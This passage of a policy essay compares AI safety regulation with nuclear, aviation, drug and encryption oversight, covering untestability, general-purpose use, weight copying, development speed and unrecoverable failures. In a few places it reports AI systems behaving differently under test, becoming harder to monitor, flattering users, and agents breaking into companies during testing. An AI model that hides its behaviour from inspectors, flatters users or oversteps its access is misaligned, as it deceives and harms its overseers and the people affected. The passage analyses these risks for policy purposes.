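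This is a strong argument about how hard the task would be. But it assumes that such an AI would have both the ability and a reason to overpower people, and accident reports can't establish that.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when it fails. Nuclear history offers concepts such as deterrence, shows what to avoid, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The warning for AI is that rivals will not accept a treaty that locks in one country's lead, and this holds even if AI has little in common with nuclear weapons.

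Hatz's review can't show how often the analogy helps, because it included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. It would probably have left out a writer who studied the comparison and found it useless. Several of the works also warn that nuclear history happened only once and can't be rerun to test a different policy.

The four views are easier to judge one difference at a time, since something that ruins one safety method may leave another intact.

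### A part that nobody can calculate

Engineers can't derive an AI model's behaviour from its design. This affects fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) most, because they need a failure rate for each part. A rate measured for a model in one situation may be badly wrong in another.

It also makes the usual way of testing aircraft less effective for AI. O'Connor describes testers starting in what they call the heart of the envelope, the conditions they are surest about. A first flight is often a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Testers then move in small steps towards the limits of the design. This works because testers know from theory which conditions matter and how an aircraft is likely to change from one step to the next. If three conditions matter and testers try ten values of each, they have 1,000 combinations to consider. For a language model, 20 features of a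 request might matter, and ten values of each give 10²⁰ combinations. A small change in wording can also sometimes change the answer completely.

Older fields had a milder version of this problem. Boiler inspectors could apply a pressure test before engineers fully understood why boilers burst. Drug regulators still can't calculate a drug's effects on a patient from its molecular structure, so they require trials. Regulators can therefore use tests even without a complete theory. But patients in a good trial resemble the patients who will take the drug, and human bodies stay much the same from year to year. AI models change over that time, and people keep finding new things to ask them.

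O'Connor is unsure whether AI is inherently harder to analyse than an aircraft or whether analysts only lack good instruments and decades of experience with it. The gap in theory affects physical containment least, because a computer with no internet connection stays disconnected however little anyone understands the model running on it.

### One model with countless uses

Safety cases, FMEA and HAZOP all start from what a system is meant to do, but a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses.

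Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for detecting sepsis. It missed two-thirds of cases, and it had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That is a serious design error, but people could find it because the tool had one purpose and hospitals could compare its warnings with patients' outcomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so a rule inside the model will block too much or too little. They would put the main defences where the harm would occur, such as in email filters and web browsers.

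Societies have handled general technologies in this way before. Electricity has countless uses, and much of its regulation applies to wiring and appliances, not to the current. Medicines are a closer parallel, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that the regulator never assessed. The difference therefore weakens the case for a single certificate of a model's safety and strengthens the case for relying on regulators who already know one sector. The FAA can judge software in a cockpit and the FDA can judge software in a medical device, but neither oversees an agent that does damage while its developer is still testing it.

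### Easy copying

Nuclear inspectors can count uranium, but someone who has an AI model's parameters can copy them in hours, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel.

In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that copying makes it futile to rely on keeping dangerous abilities scarce. They estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would rather spend the effort on resilience, for instance by helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their own computers before attackers do.

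According to several works in Hatz's review, it is more promising to control advanced chips, which are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on them can do more to limit who trains the next model than who runs one that is already public.

Encryption software was an earlier case. The American government restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This outcome is encouraging, but encryption is mainly a means of defence. Tools that search software for flaws are a better comparison, because both attackers and defenders have used them for years. Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders gained more, though they admit that teenagers could bring down major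 websites for a time in the early internet.

Copying can also make a recall easier or impossible. SharkNinja had to reach the owners of 1.8 million pressure cookers one by one, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o from its own computers within days. A company that keeps control of its model can recall it faster and more completely than any manufacturer can recall a product, but it can't recall a model after publishing the parameters, because others may have copies.

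### Behaviour that changes under inspection

Unlike a valve, people and companies behave differently when an inspector is present. Dobbe warns that behaviour may also change before an audit of an AI system. Older fields learned to allow for this. The NRC forbids nuclear plants from warning their staff that an inspector is coming, and the European Union has tested new car models on the road since Volkswagen's fraud.

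With AI, the system being tested may recognise the test and behave differently. This weakens safety cases that rest on test results, as well as audits that use artificial tasks. Inspectors can still make unannounced checks on real use, but these reveal rare failures only after they have happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by a model as an engineering problem. They rightly note that a developer can examine a model's internals and rerun the same situation at will, which no inspector could do with the night-shift workers at a nuclear plant. This advantage may be shrinking, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

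### Failures with no second attempt

Most of the institutions that made flying safer needed crashes to learn from. The Comet investigation, the NTSB and many safety laws depend on enough people being left after an accident to study it and act. If an AI could cause an unrecoverable disaster, none of them would work for it.

Even a long record without a disaster would be weaker evidence of safety if the disaster would leave no survivors. By the 3 / *t* formula, a long period without a failure normally puts an upper limit on the failure rate. But people can look back only if they have survived, so they would always find that no such disaster had happened, whatever the true rate was.

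Spacecraft engineers get no second attempt, but when they fail they lose only one machine. Accidental nuclear war is the closest precedent for AI. The military could study near misses, but Sagan found that it often failed to learn from them. The scientists at Asilomar chose precaution, but they had little to lose by pausing at the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. This is a good argument for research. However, astronomers could settle the question by observing the asteroid years before any impact, while the evidence that settles it for AI might be the behaviour of the dangerous system itself.

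Near misses are therefore more useful for AI than for aircraft, provided that small failures resemble large ones. In 1974 a United crew almost hit the same mountain that a TWA crew later hit, so the near miss warned of exactly the accident that followed. The 2026 incidents in which agents broke into companies clearly showed the danger of careless containment, but it is less clear what they show about a much more capable model, which may fail in ways its predecessors could not.

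### Speed

According to the FAA, certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. The 737 MAX, a modified version of an older type, took about five.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR's original data, as described in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), showed this length doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over *m* months, the task length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/7) at the older rate and 2^(*m*/3.6) at the newer one.

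| Process | Duration | Growth in task length at the older rate | At the newer rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| White House task force on AI | 120 days | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| NRC's new deadline for reactor applications | 18 months | 6 times | 32 times |
| Interval between INPO's visits to a plant | About 2 years | 11 times | 100 times |
| Certification of the 737 MAX | About 5 years | 380 times | 100,000 times |

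No one knows whether such growth can continue for five years, so the last row is not a forecast. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete also does not make it twice as dangerous, and METR's tasks are largely software. But even the growth in the 18-month row is a problem for any regulator that must describe in advance what it will inspect. Rapid change most weakens certification, technical standards and estimates that rely on years of operating records. It affects incident reporting less, because a 15-day deadline is still short compared with 3.6 months.

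Older industries sometimes moved quickly too. The Air Force put the Atlas F into service and retired the whole fleet within three years. But each missile took a long time to build, while a developer can release a new AI model to millions of people in a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of invention. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to reorganize their plants around it. They think hospitals and airlines will adopt AI just as slowly, and for good reasons.

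Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examined whether competition was driving the aviation industry to adopt AI recklessly, and found little sign of it. Companies were moving slowly, especially where a failure could bring down an aircraft, because regulators require software whose behaviour engineers can predict. The pace of adoption therefore depended on certification rather than on progress in AI research.

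Hunt studied companies that had been strictly regulated for decades and whose failures everyone could see. Competition with Airbus still hurried Boeing into the 737 MAX. An aircraft needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, but a frontier AI developer needs none to train a model, connect it to tools and run it on the developer's own network, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began.
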